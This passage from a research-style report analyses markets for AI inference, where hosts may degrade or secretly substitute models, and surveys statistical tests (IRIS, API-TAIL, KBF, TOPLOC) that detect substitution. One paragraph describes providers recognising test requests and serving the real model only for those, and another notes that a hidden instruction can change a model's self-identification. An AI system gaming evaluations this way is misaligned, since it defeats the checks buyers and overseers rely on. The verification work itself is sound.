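| Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud, Together | At least 80% | 72% to 73% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |
| vLLM (free hosting software) | At least 80% | 76% |
| SGLang (free hosting software) | At least 80% | 73% |

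Four commercial hosts scored between 72% and 73% on format, almost the same as the free software SGLang. A host running SGLang with the real weights could expect about that score, so these failures look more like a shared software problem than four separate decisions to cheat.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such a problem can arise. An engineer ran the model on vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls, when Moonshot's service made nearly 1,300 on the same test. The first fault was that vLLM discarded a setting it didn't recognise. The text sent to the model therefore lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model often just continued the conversation in plain text. Another fault turned empty messages into stray computer code in the middle of the prompt. The third was in the program that reads tool calls, which threw out valid ones if their labels lacked an expected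 prefix.

After fixes, the count rose to about 1,000. In most of the remaining failures, the model requested a tool that the user had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with an extra component that vLLM lacked. Moonshot fixed the first two faults by changing files it had published with the model. Until then, a host using the correct weights and Moonshot's own files could still have provided a service that failed most of the time.

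Moonshot AI later traced many other complaints to the settings that control randomness in a model's answers. But its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports "widespread" differences between hosts and Moonshot's own service. The company expanded the verifier to six tests, including one with long maths problems because shorter tests can miss damage from coarse rounding. Some of the gap may therefore come from choices that save hosts money. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) newsletter promotes the official service as better at tool calls. The vLLM investigation is useful partly because it found faults on both sides.

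### Differences between identical chips

Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured how much speed varies among nominally identical GPUs when nobody has made a mistake. They ran the same programs on more than 90% of the GPUs in each of five large computing centres, for a total of 18,800 hours. Within a centre, the gap between the fast and slow ends of the normal range averaged 8% of the median, so two chips picked at random would usually differ by less. This range excludes outliers, some of which took 1.5 times as long as the median chip.

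Small differences in manufacturing mean that some chips need more power than others for the same work. Each chip lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit. On one cluster, the researchers confirmed that every chip was set to run at 1,530 megahertz, but under load they ran at between 1,300 and 1,440. Variation between chips was 22% when training an image model and only 1% for a program that spent most of its time waiting for memory. The results were consistent across days and times of day.

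Newer chips have the same problem. *PRISM* reports a spread of up to 14% from a study of more than 20,000 GPUs of four generations, including Nvidia's H100 and H200. *GEM* found variation in chips from Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia. The variation grew as the chips processed more requests at once, because heavier loads push them closer to their thermal limits.

Customers who rent many chips are more exposed to slow chips, because the chips often have to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. If one chip in ten is slow, an eight-chip server has a 57% chance of containing at least one.

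Differences of this size are unlikely to drive good providers away by themselves. If the worse service in the numerical example is worth 8% less than the better one, it is worth $2.76 per million tokens. Buyers would pay up to that much even if they assumed every provider offered the worse service, and the better provider's cost is only $2.00. Adverse selection requires quality differences larger than the good provider's margin. The 1.5-times outliers could be that bad, since such a chip does only two-thirds of the work in an hour. These measurements come from supercomputers and companies' own clusters, so they don't show whether rental firms give their slow chips to the customers least likely to check.

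### Whether the market is unravelling

If this market were unravelling in the way Akerlof described, better providers would be leaving, and prices and trade would be falling.

Trade in chips has not collapsed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes high prices and almost no availability in early 2026. Continued trade is only weak evidence that buyers are satisfied with quality, because in a shortage they accept chips they would otherwise turn down.

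Parikh's audit is better evidence against unravelling in the market for open-weight models. It found that 92 of 96 endpoints were at least running the right model, whereas a fully unravelled market would have few faithful hosts left. He and colleagues tracked hosts of such models over 43 days and found that prices rarely changed. Some hosts left, and others became less accurate without announcing a change. The exits fit Akerlof's account only if the better hosts left first, and showing that would require a record of each host's quality before it left.

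Unofficial resellers look more like Akerlof's sellers, a comparison Zhang and colleagues also make. Four of the 17 services they studied had closed by publication, but they don't link the closures to quality. The evidence is mixed on whether price helps buyers tell resellers apart, which buyers couldn't do in a simple lemons market. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and only two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the sample wasn't random. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy. One service they tested charged about 28% less than the official price for GPT and Gemini models and had two mismatches among its eight endpoints, while another charged 9% more for those models and had four.

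If the flags are right, only 30% of the cheap resellers supplied the model they advertised. Under the assumptions of the numerical example, such a market would have no trade, but these services were operating. Their customers may not know how common substitution is. Alternatively, a substitute may still be worth more to them than it costs to supply, especially if they cannot buy from the developer. In that case bad service can survive indefinitely, and closures would be a poor measure of the harm.

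The closest thing to a documented withdrawal is a comment in an April 2026 Hacker News thread. The operator of Glama, a gateway that passes requests to model providers, wrote that it "had to delist all third-party providers" because some were obviously lying about their rounding. If the account is accurate, honest providers lost business because the gateway couldn't tell them from the others, which is the mechanism Akerlof described. But this is one person's account, and it doesn't include how many providers were involved or how much they sold. Another commenter argued that the well-known providers most people use have no incentive to cheat so obviously.

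There is also little evidence that customers are moving to official channels. Moonshot encourages them to switch, but there are no figures on how many have. The 187 papers in the CISPA study suggest the opposite, since the researchers used resellers despite the risk, often because the official service was unavailable where they worked. Some sellers have responded to doubts with "model verification passed" badges, which a dishonest seller can copy for free.

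A proper test for unravelling would follow the same providers for a year or more, recording quality, price and sales, to see whether the better ones lose money and leave. None of these audits does that. Even the first step, identifying the good providers, takes repeated measurement. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag.

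## What a noisy test does to the market

When 40% of providers are faithful, buyers will pay at most $1.80 per million tokens for service that costs $2.00 to supply faithfully, so trade stops. A perfect test would restore trade, because buyers would pay up to $3.00 to any provider that passed. Real tests flag some faithful providers and pass some degraded ones, but can still restore it. The accuracy they need depends mostly on whether providers can change their quality.

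### The value of a pass

A test's false alarm rate, *α*, is the share of faithful providers it flags, and its miss rate, *β*, is the share of degraded providers it passes. Lowering both rates makes the test a more precise signal of quality. If *α* is 5% and *β* is 30%, faithful providers pass 95% of the time and degraded ones 30% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates, (1 − *α*)/*β*, is the likelihood ratio of a pass, here about 3.2. If it were 1, both kinds of provider would pass equally often and buyers would learn nothing from the result.

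Take 100 providers, 40 of them faithful. This test passes 38 faithful providers and 18 degraded ones, so a buyer who picks one of those 56 at random has a 68% chance of faithful service. In general, if *q* is the faithful share before the test, the buyer's belief after a pass is

*r* = *q*(1 − *α*) / [*q*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *q*)*β*].

Odds are often easier to work with. The odds of faithful service after a pass are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the example, odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, become 2.11, which is again a probability of 68%.

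The buyer's belief after a pass depends on the starting share of faithful providers as well as on the test. If only 10% of providers were faithful, a pass on the same test would leave the buyer 26% confident that the provider is faithful.

The test also flags 2 faithful providers and 42 degraded ones. Service from a flagged provider is worth $1.09 on average, which is less than either faithful or degraded service costs to supply, so flagged providers sell nothing.

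### When quality is fixed

Suppose that providers can't change their quality, like the owner of a slow fleet of chips. Each takes one free test before selling, every buyer sees the result, and buyers bid up to the expected value of the service. A provider that passes can then charge $1.00 + $2.00 × *r*. Faithful providers stay only if *r* reaches the 50% threshold, so at least as many faithful providers as degraded ones must pass:

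0.4(1 − *α*) ≥ 0.6*β*, or equivalently *β* ≤ ⅔(1 − *α*).

A noisy test can bring trade back if its miss rate is no more than two thirds of the rate at which faithful sellers pass. With 5% false alarms, faithful sellers pass 95% of the time, so a miss rate of 63% is low enough.

That standard is very lenient. A test that passes almost two thirds of degraded providers still raises surplus from zero to about 30 cents per million tokens of capacity, out of a possible 40. Cutting the miss rate to 30% adds only another 4 cents. Once the market is open, false alarms reduce surplus more than misses do, because each faithful provider kept out loses $1.00 of surplus, while each degraded provider let in loses only 20 cents. Degraded providers are more numerous, but an extra percentage point of false alarms still costs more than three times as much as an extra point of misses.

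The test must miss much less often if faithful providers can rent out their chips instead. If that option raised the threshold to 65%, as in the earlier example, the highest acceptable miss rate would fall from 63% to 34%. A chip shortage can therefore make a test inadequate even if its accuracy stays the same.

### When providers choose their quality

Now suppose each provider chooses between faithful and degraded service before the test. It must then sell the service it submitted, pays its costs only if it passes and sells, and faces no later checks or penalties. Buyers know the current share of faithful providers and still bid up to expected value.

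With 40% of providers faithful, 5% false alarms and 30% misses, the price after a pass is $2.357. The expected profits per million tokens are

- faithful: 0.95 × ($2.357 − $2.00) = $0.339
- degraded: 0.30 × ($2.357 − $1.20) = $0.347

Degrading is slightly more profitable for a provider, even though the miss rate is less than half what the market could tolerate when quality was fixed. A provider that degrades usually fails the test, but it earns enough extra on each sale to make up for those failures.

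Some faithful providers therefore switch to degrading. As the faithful share falls, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a provider is faithful, so the price drops. Each cent off the price costs faithful providers 0.95 cents on average and degraded providers only 0.30, because faithful providers make more sales. Degrading becomes relatively more profitable, and more providers switch. Once the faithful share falls below 24%, the price after a pass is less than $2.00 and trade stops.

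The same process can run upwards. To find the tipping point, set the two profits equal:

(1 − *α*)(*P* − *C*) = *β*(*P* − *c*), so *P* = [(1 − *α*)*C* − *βc*] / (1 − *α* − *β*).

Here *P* is the price after a pass, and *C* and *c* are the costs of faithful and degraded service. In the example, *P* = ($1.90 − $0.36)/0.65 = $2.369. Buyers will pay that if they are 68.5% confident that the service is faithful, or odds of 2.17. Dividing by the likelihood ratio of 3.17 gives odds of 0.685 before the test, or a faithful share of about 40.7%. Above that share, faithful service is more profitable and the share rises towards 100%, while below it the market moves towards no trade.

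The table repeats the calculation for other miss rates, with false alarms held at 5%.

| Miss rate | Faithful share needed for trade if quality is fixed | Tipping point if providers choose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% | 25% |
| 30% | 24% | 41% |
| 40% | 30% | 61% |
| 50% | 34% | 90% |
| 60% | 39% | None |

When the miss rate is above 53%, there is no tipping point. Even if every other provider were faithful and a pass fetched the full $3.00, a provider would earn more by degrading than the 95 cents it would earn by staying faithful. So the test with a 63% miss rate, which was good enough to reopen the market when quality was fixed, can't keep providers faithful when they can choose their quality.

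If a market starts with a faithful share of 40%, a miss rate of 29% leads to fully faithful service, while a miss rate of 30% leads to no trade. The change is this abrupt because the example assumes that providers all have the same costs and no scruples, and that buyers know the faithful share exactly, so a real market is unlikely to be as sensitive. With more varied providers, the change would be gradual, but the same test could still lead to either of two stable outcomes.

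The assumption about costs matters more. A buyer can test a token service with a small sample, so a provider that fails has spent little, but a host that builds a cluster for one customer spends most of the money before the customer can test anything. If providers in the example had to pay their full costs before the test, faithful ones would earn 24 cents on average and degraded ones would lose 49 cents, so the same test would comfortably deter degradation.

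Buyers still need the test once every provider offers faithful service. At that point every flag is a false alarm, so buyers may be tempted to stop testing. If they did, providers would earn more by degrading their service than by keeping it faithful, and the share of faithful providers would start to fall again.

### Harm to a market that already works

Levin's result that better-informed buyers trade more doesn't apply to the compute example, because demand there can rise with the price. In the 60% market, buyers would refuse service at $1.50, because only degraded providers would sell at that price, but would buy it at $2.10.

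A poor test can do slight harm in the 60% market. With quality fixed and no test, this market produces 52 cents of surplus per million tokens of capacity. A test with 5% false alarms and 63% misses keeps out 3 faithful providers out of every 100 providers in the market, which loses $3.00, and about 15 degraded ones, which saves $2.96. The test therefore leaves this market slightly worse off, although it rescued the 40% market. Cutting the miss rate to 30% would raise surplus to about 55 cents.

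Roberts (2015), in *The Effects of Buyer Information on Consumer and Total Welfare*, shows why this can happen. When all buyers see the same imperfect signal, it divides the goods into groups, and each group becomes a separate lemons market. Sellers of high-quality goods that land in a bad group can no longer get an acceptable price. In Levin's model, buyers learn only whether a good is above or below a threshold. Roberts points out that with two levels of quality, this amounts to perfect information, so no high-quality good ends up in the wrong group.

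Roberts assumes that even the worst goods are worth at least as much to buyers as to sellers. This is true for some compute customers, such as those who want emails sorted and value degraded service at $1.50. If all buyers in the 60% market were like this, a test with 5% false alarms and 30% misses would reduce surplus from 72 cents to 69 cents. The flagged degraded providers would keep selling at a lower price, which saves nothing, while the flagged faithful providers would leave. For customers with harder work, degraded service is worth less than it costs to provide, so keeping it out of the market is a gain.

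A test can also raise total surplus while leaving buyers worse off. Suppose 100 providers, 60 of them faithful, compete for 80 buyers. With no test, competition pushes the price down to $2.00, the least that faithful providers will accept, and buyers gain 20 cents on average. With a perfect test, the 80 buyers compete for the 60 faithful providers and bid the price up to $3.00, so they gain nothing. Roberts finds that this can happen when sellers outnumber buyers. In the current chip shortage, buyers are already competing for capacity, so they have little to lose this way.

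In *Lemonade from Lemons*, Kartik and Zhong (2023) reach the related conclusion that when a seller posts a single price, the buyer can often do better with partial information than with full information. Many compute providers post prices, but the paper's main model assumes that no sale is wasteful, which again limits it to customers with easy work.

### Buyers who test separately

Large customers often run their own tests and keep the results to themselves. This can undermine even a good test, because a provider that fails with one buyer can try another.

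In *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, Akkar (2025) studies a seller who visits buyers in random order until one accepts. Each buyer has a private signal of quality but doesn't know how many others have already refused. A visit is itself evidence of low quality, because low-quality sellers are refused more often and so make more visits. Akkar mentions the British bank HBOS, which lent to many borrowers whom better-established banks had refused. Regulators blamed its collapse partly on this problem.

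In the 40% market, suppose each buyer runs a separate test with 5% false alarms and 30% misses. If there are two buyers, a buyer should lower its estimate of the chance of faithful service from 40% to 29% just because a provider has approached it. A degraded provider fails both tests 49% of the time, so it finds a buyer 51% of the time. With three buyers this rises to 66%, just inside the two-thirds limit. With four it is 76%, the same as under a single test with a 76% miss rate, even though each test is as accurate as before. Buyers can then no longer accept every provider that passes and still pay a price faithful providers would take.

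In Akkar's model, adding buyers eventually reduces surplus to what it would be if nobody had any information, unless some signal proves high quality beyond doubt. A compute test would need a miss rate of zero to provide that signal.

The result depends on buyers not seeing earlier rejections. This is realistic for reserved clusters, which a host offers privately to one customer after another, but less so for tokens, because a provider serves many customers at once and public audits like Parikh's name the endpoints that fail. The result also depends on the tests making independent mistakes. If every buyer used the same benchmark, a degraded provider that failed it once would probably keep failing, and would gain little by trying other buyers. Akkar also assumes that high and low quality cost the seller the same, but faithful and degraded service have different costs. The mechanism still applies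 because both kinds of provider want to sell at $2.00 or more, but Akkar's conclusions about surplus don't apply exactly.

Akkar shows that more information about sellers a buyer was going to accept always raises surplus, while more information about sellers the buyer was going to reject lowers it, unless the buyer would be right to accept a seller whom everyone else had refused. Retesting has a similar asymmetry in the running example, though there it comes from providers' incentives. Suppose providers choose their quality, results are public and repeated tests make independent mistakes. The tipping point is then 41% faithful with a single test, 11% if providers must pass twice, and 85% if those that fail may try once more. An appeals process that seems fair to honest providers can thus do a lot of harm, because most of the providers that use it will be degraded.

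Buyers also differ in skill. In *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer 2020), the buyers are employers who vary in how well they can judge applicants, and good workers can prove themselves through education that is costly and otherwise useless. If employers' only mistake is to accept some bad workers, skilled employers profit by hiring good workers who skipped the education and paying them less than they are worth. Less skilled employers have to require the education or pay a low wage. If enough good workers skip the education, the pool of workers without it improves, so less skilled employers start hiring from it too, and still more good workers can skip it. Several stable outcomes may therefore exist, and everyone prefers those with less education.

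By analogy, faithful compute providers might give up expensive guarantees once enough customers could test for themselves. Kurlat and Scheuer's model requires each buyer to have limited demand, since otherwise the most expert would buy everything. Compute buyers do have limited needs, and they differ in expertise. But Kurlat and Scheuer also assume that more expert buyers know everything less expert buyers know, which fits poorly when one customer tests maths and another tests tool calls. A bigger difference is that a worker is equally productive for every employer, whereas a token provider can send the real model to customers who check and a rounded copy to those who don't, in which case expert buyers protect only themselves.

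Buyers who can test providers can make the market worse for those who can't. Suppose experts with a perfect test buy from 25 of the 60 faithful providers in a market of 100. Of the 75 providers left, 35 are faithful, or 47%. That is below the 50% threshold, so everyone else stops buying, and average surplus drops from 52 cents to 25. Roberts describes this crowding out, in which informed buyers take the good products and leave a worse mix behind. It happens only when faithful providers are short of capacity, which is plausible for rented chips in a shortage but less so for a token host that can easily add capacity.

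### Providers that respond to the test

Faithful providers may stop offering other evidence of quality once a good test exists. *Market signaling with grades* (Daley and Green, 2014) models sellers who can send a costly signal to buyers who also see a noisy grade. If the grade is informative enough relative to the difference in signalling costs between good and bad sellers, the good sellers no longer use the signal to separate themselves completely. With two types of seller, all of them send the same signal if good sellers are common enough. Otherwise, only some of the bad sellers send the same signal as the good ones. Green gives an example in the business school magazine Kellogg Insight, where he says Honda offered a less generous car warranty than Hyundai because its reputation already reassured buyers.

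The model applies only if the signal costs good sellers less, every buyer can see the grade, and sellers can't change their quality. Reserved clusters nearly meet these conditions. If SemiAnalysis' ratings are good enough, a host with fast chips can skip the free trial week, which is expensive when chips are scarce. Token services fit the model less well because their quality can change overnight. For them, a single good grade does not replace a guarantee that refunds customers for degraded service, which gives the provider a reason to maintain quality.

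Degraded providers may respond to a test by learning to pass it. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) models applicants who spend effort to raise a noisy score and an examiner who approves or rejects them after seeing it. Raising the score is easier for better applicants, but the effort doesn't make anyone better. More precision helps the examiner when the score is fairly noisy but hurts when it is already precise. By then, luck decides few cases, so removing more noise helps little. But effort now leads to approval more reliably, so more unqualified applicants make the effort. Wrongful rejections continue to fall while wrongful approvals rise.

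The effect can be large. In one of Si and Zhou's examples, applicants' types are spread evenly from 5 to 15, and the examiner benefits only from approving those above 11. By their formula, as the noise disappears, everyone above about 7.8 makes the effort and gets approved, so nearly half of those approved are unqualified.

For a token provider, the equivalent effort would be recognising test requests and using the real model only for those. This is more valuable when the test is more precise. In the 40% market, with a 30% miss rate, a degraded provider that could pass as often as a faithful one would earn an extra 75 cents per million tokens. With a 10% miss rate, providers that passed could charge a higher price and a degraded provider would be less likely to pass by luck, so the extra profit would rise to $1.30. These figures assume that few other providers are cheating in the same way.

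The pitfall therefore mainly affects tests that providers can recognise, such as published sets of questions. If test requests look exactly like ordinary ones, a provider can pass reliably only by serving the real model all the time, which benefits customers.

Si and Zhou's remedy is for the examiner to commit in advance to a higher standard, one that unqualified applicants won't find worth meeting. More precision then always helps, although the examiner has to turn away some good applicants. Moonshot AI could hardly raise the cut-off for tool calls in its verifier, because its own service clears it only narrowly. The pitfall also disappears when two applicants compete for one place, because the examiner takes the one with the better score. A customer choosing a single provider is in a similar position, but a gateway that lists every provider above a cut-off is not.

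### A test designed to increase sales

A marketplace may prefer an inaccurate test. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras (2025), in *Persuasion in Lemons Markets*, consider a designer who knows the quality of every seller's product and decides in advance how much to tell buyers. They assume that only the better products are worth more to buyers than they cost to supply, as in the compute example. A designer that cares only about surplus should reveal everything, but one that wants as many sales as possible should mix bad products with good ones until the price falls to the good sellers' cost.

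In the 40% market, that means passing all 40 faithful providers and 40 of the 60 degraded ones, a miss rate of two thirds. The price is $2.00, and 80 providers make sales, compared with 40 under full disclosure. If each sells a million tokens, total sales are $160 instead of $120, so a marketplace charging 5% collects $8 instead of $6. Buyers break even in both cases. Each faithful provider loses the $1.00 it would have earned under full disclosure, and average surplus falls from 40 cents to 32.

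A compute marketplace could plausibly do this, since it can measure the providers it lists and decide what a "verified" badge requires. The model shows only that the marketplace would have a motive. It also assumes that each provider's quality is fixed, and the plan fails if providers can choose their quality. At a price of $2.00, faithful providers earn nothing, while degraded ones earn an average of 53 cents, including those that fail the test. The faithful providers would switch, buyers would stop paying, and the marketplace would lose its commission. To keep providers from degrading their service, the marketplace would need a miss rate below 56%, even if the test had no false alarms and every provider started out faithful.

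## Testing a service by its outputs

In the 40% market, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can keep providers from degrading their service only if it misses fewer than about 30% of those that do. Buyers of tokens usually have to reach that accuracy from the replies alone. Whether they can depends mostly on how much the substitute model's replies differ from the original's.

### What the replies reveal

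The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. When Cai and colleagues asked each model 500 times, it usually named the right family and developer but gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction telling the model that it was Llama often changed its answer.

Buyers can also compare benchmark scores. In the same study, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. That gap is only about twice the normal variation between repeated runs. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit copy did better, with 33.2% against 29.6%. Scores also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If the provider doesn't disclose its temperature, a slightly low score may be due to that setting rather than to substitution.

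Fingerprinting means training a classifier to recognize a model from patterns in its text. Earlier researchers had used this method to tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 pieces of text from each version of four models. Their accuracy in telling an original from its 8-bit copy was 49% to 52%, no better than guessing.

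If a model is open-weight, a buyer can run a trusted copy and statistically compare its replies with the provider's. Irena Gao and colleagues proposed such a test in 2024, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the provider runs the advertised model, its replies should match the trusted copy's about as often as the trusted copy's replies match each other. To see how large a gap between these rates could arise by chance, the buyer repeatedly shuffles replies between the two sets and recalculates the gap. Cai and colleagues tried the test with 25 prompts on copies of models whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits. It rarely detected the rounding in smaller models and did better on larger ones. But when only 20% of the replies came from the rounded copy, it flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

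Token probabilities contain more information than text because they can change even when the chosen word does not. A buyer with a trusted copy of the model can compare its probabilities directly with the provider's, and Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software test. But not every provider shows token probabilities, and the values vary somewhat between chips and between versions of the hosting software.

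### One test step by step

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for open-weight models that needs only one reply to each prompt from the provider. A buyer would run it as follows:

1. Take 100 prompts from records of ordinary chats and send each to the provider once, limiting replies to 30 tokens.
2. Run a trusted copy of the model with the same settings and collect 100 replies to each prompt.
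3. Use the trusted copy to score every reply. At each position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply, so unlikely wording scores high.
4. For each prompt, find the share of the 100 local replies that scored lower than the provider's, splitting ties at random.
5. Check whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

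If the provider runs the same model, its reply is effectively one more draw from the trusted copy and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. A different model's replies tend to bunch up, often at the high end. To measure the bunching, the buyer sorts the *n* shares from lowest to highest, calls them *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and calculates

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]².

Suppose a buyer tests two providers with four prompts each. The first provider's shares are 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, which are close to evenly spread and give a test statistic of 0.02. The second provider's shares are 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, which give 0.47. The cut-off for a 5% false alarm rate is roughly 0.44, so the buyer would flag the second provider.

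Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that substituted a rounded copy on anywhere from none to all of their requests, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For three small models, the averages were 39%, 59% and 64% with 4-bit copies, and 5%, 5% and 13% with 8-bit copies. The test was therefore no better than random flagging at detecting 8-bit copies of two of the models. Detection improves as the share of substituted requests rises, so the rate for full substitution must be higher than these averages, but the averages don't establish that 100 prompts would be enough for the 40% market.

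Gao's test also found a difference in more than 95% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B on two commercial hosts, compared with 9% when the researchers moved their own copy to another type of chip. These results do not show why the hosts differed. At a third host, the test found a difference in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

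### The cost of finding partial substitution

A provider can mix models, sending some requests to the advertised one and some to a cheaper one. Suppose a substitute's replies score *d* higher on average than the original's, and individual scores have a standard deviation of *σ*. If the provider substitutes on a share *s* of requests, the average score rises by only *sd*. The random error in an average of *n* replies is *σ*/√*n*. For 5% false alarms and 30% misses, the rise has to be about 2.17 times that error, which means that

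*n* ≈ 4.7 × *σ*²/(*sd*)².

If *d* is half of *σ*, the buyer needs about 19 replies to catch a provider that substitutes on every request, 75 if it substitutes on half of them, and 1,900 if it substitutes on 10%. Cutting the share to a tenth means the buyer needs a hundred times as many replies, because replies vary randomly. A better choice of score can reduce *σ*/*d*, but the number of replies still grows with the inverse square of the share. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own test, in which the number of prompts grows with the inverse square of a small shift in the model's token probabilities.

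The exception is a substitute that sometimes writes replies the real model almost never would. The buyer can then look for one such reply instead of comparing averages. Suppose half of the substitute's replies are of this kind. With full substitution, two requests have a 75% chance of producing one. With 10% substitution, it takes 24 requests to have a 70% chance, so the number of requests needed rises about twelvefold instead of a hundredfold. But the chance of a false alarm over 24 requests stays below 5% only if the real model writes such replies no more than about 0.2% of the time.

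*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a July 2026 test that uses this exception. The buyer asks a service for random numbers or short random strings of digits. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own biases. IRIS turns each string into 179 measurements, such as how often each digit appears and how long the repeated runs are. A classifier trained on known models then estimates how likely it is that the advertised model wrote the string. Before querying the suspect service, the buyer runs a small trial on known models to work out how many requests the test will need.

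The researchers simulated mixed services from the real replies of 17 models. For a typical pair of models, IRIS needed about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests to separate honest services from ones that substituted on 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of requests, so halving the share doubled the number of requests needed. "Separate" means that a batch from the mixed service had a 95% chance of looking more suspicious than an honest batch, which is an easier standard than meeting a fixed false alarm rate. The version for practical use makes 80 requests, and the number it needs for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the substituted share. It caught 30% substitution 85% of the time with 1.7% false alarms, but these figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs because the models were too alike. Many of those pairs were close relatives, which are natural candidates for covert substitution.

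Failing to detect substitution matters less to the market when it affects only a small share of requests. In the running example, a provider that degrades 10% of requests saves 8 cents per million tokens. Its service is then worth $2.80 instead of $3.00, which is still well above the $2.00 that faithful service costs.

### Harmless differences

Two honest hosts of the same model will often give different replies, even with randomness switched off. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then another 4 leaves 1,000, because each step rounds down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. In a language model, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests are in the same batch. A tiny rounding difference can change which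 of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then be completely different.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always picked the likeliest token, and still produced 80 different replies. Cai and colleagues ran two models on their own machines, compared the outputs with those from commercial services on 100 prompts, and never found an exact match. Engineers can remove this variation when the chip and software stay the same, but a buyer comparing several hosts can't assume they all use the same setup.

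Hosts' settings cause larger differences. One host may add a default instruction and another may discourage repetition, so a buyer who compares both with a single reference setup will accuse honest hosts. *KBF* tested the right model 30 times with varied instructions, temperatures and supporting documents. An implementation of Gao's test raised a false alarm in 29 of these tests, and IRIS raised one in 6.

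The usual fix is to collect many honest setups and flag a provider only if its outputs match none of them, which makes tests less sensitive. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allowed for 16 to 19 honest setups per experiment in *API-TAIL*. With these allowed, neither Gao's test nor the rank-based test ever detected 10% substitution using 200 requests in the paper's main comparisons.

The paper's own method, API-TAIL, does better because honest settings tend to shift all of a host's replies together, whereas partial substitution adds a few odd ones. It uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how surprising each reply is, compared with what the copy would normally write. It then finds the temperature that best centres the whole batch, which absorbs most of the shift from honest settings, and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. In one experiment,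 honest setups could produce up to 7 such replies in 200, so 8 or more would trigger a flag.

API-TAIL's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Replies from an unrelated model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were easy to detect. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model at the same size. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B on 10% of requests, API-TAIL detected it 33% of the time using short replies. In one setting with long replies, it detected the older release no more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution.

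API-TAIL's honest setups include copies of the model rounded to 8 and 4 bits, and its false alarm rate is low partly because it accepts this rounding. A buyer who paid for a 16-bit model would need to remove those copies from the honest set. Whether rounding is acceptable depends on what the provider promised, so no statistical method can decide it.

### Closed models and later changes

Buyers cannot run a trusted copy of GPT or Claude, so they have to use the developer's own service as the reference. *KBF* does this with moderately obscure questions that one model answers the same way every time and others answer differently. Every good model answers common questions correctly, and a model's answers to very obscure ones change each time, so neither kind can identify a model. A consistent wrong answer works as well as a correct one, because the test checks only for agreement with the official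 service.

The buyer asks the official model to propose numerical facts, asks about each one again with different wording and settings, and keeps the questions whose answers don't change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this left 224 questions. When the researchers asked these again, 1.3% of the official service's answers differed from its earlier ones. Because that rate could be low by chance, the test uses a cautious upper estimate of about 4.4%. It would then flag a reseller at about 16 mismatches, or 7%.

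In trials on 16 models, *KBF* caught all 155 substitutions that a seller might plausibly make for profit and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. Sixteen cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test with a 17% false alarm rate would raise none about one time in 20. But *KBF* also raised none in 28 further trials with newer models or in the 30 trials with varied settings. To detect partial substitution, the buyer has to ask every question twice. The test caught 95% of these cases when the share of requests sent to the substitute reached 15% to 34% for cheap substitutes, and 22% to 55% for models in the same price class.

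This kind of test cannot detect a substitution made by the developer. If OpenAI served a rounded copy of GPT-6 Astra from the day of release, every reseller's service would be compared with that copy. A buyer who kept old answers could notice a later change, but could not tell whether it was an improvement, a fault or a way to save money.

A pass also covers only the period tested, because a provider can switch models later or only at night. Spreading requests over the whole day would cover the night too, but a switch that lasts eight hours affects only a third of the requests, so the test can need nine times as many. Repeated testing also creates false alarms. An honest provider tested weekly, with a 5% false alarm rate per test, has a 93% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. If buyers act only when an immediate retest also fails, the chance that they act on a false alarm falls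 to about 12%, assuming the two tests make independent errors, but they will miss more substitution.

### Tests that need the provider's help

A provider that wants to prove it is faithful can give the buyer evidence along with the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes before choosing a token. Once every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the last layer, because rounding errors disturb large values least. Compressed, these values take up 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. Saving the whole layer at every token would take 8,192 bytes per token for the smallest model in the study.

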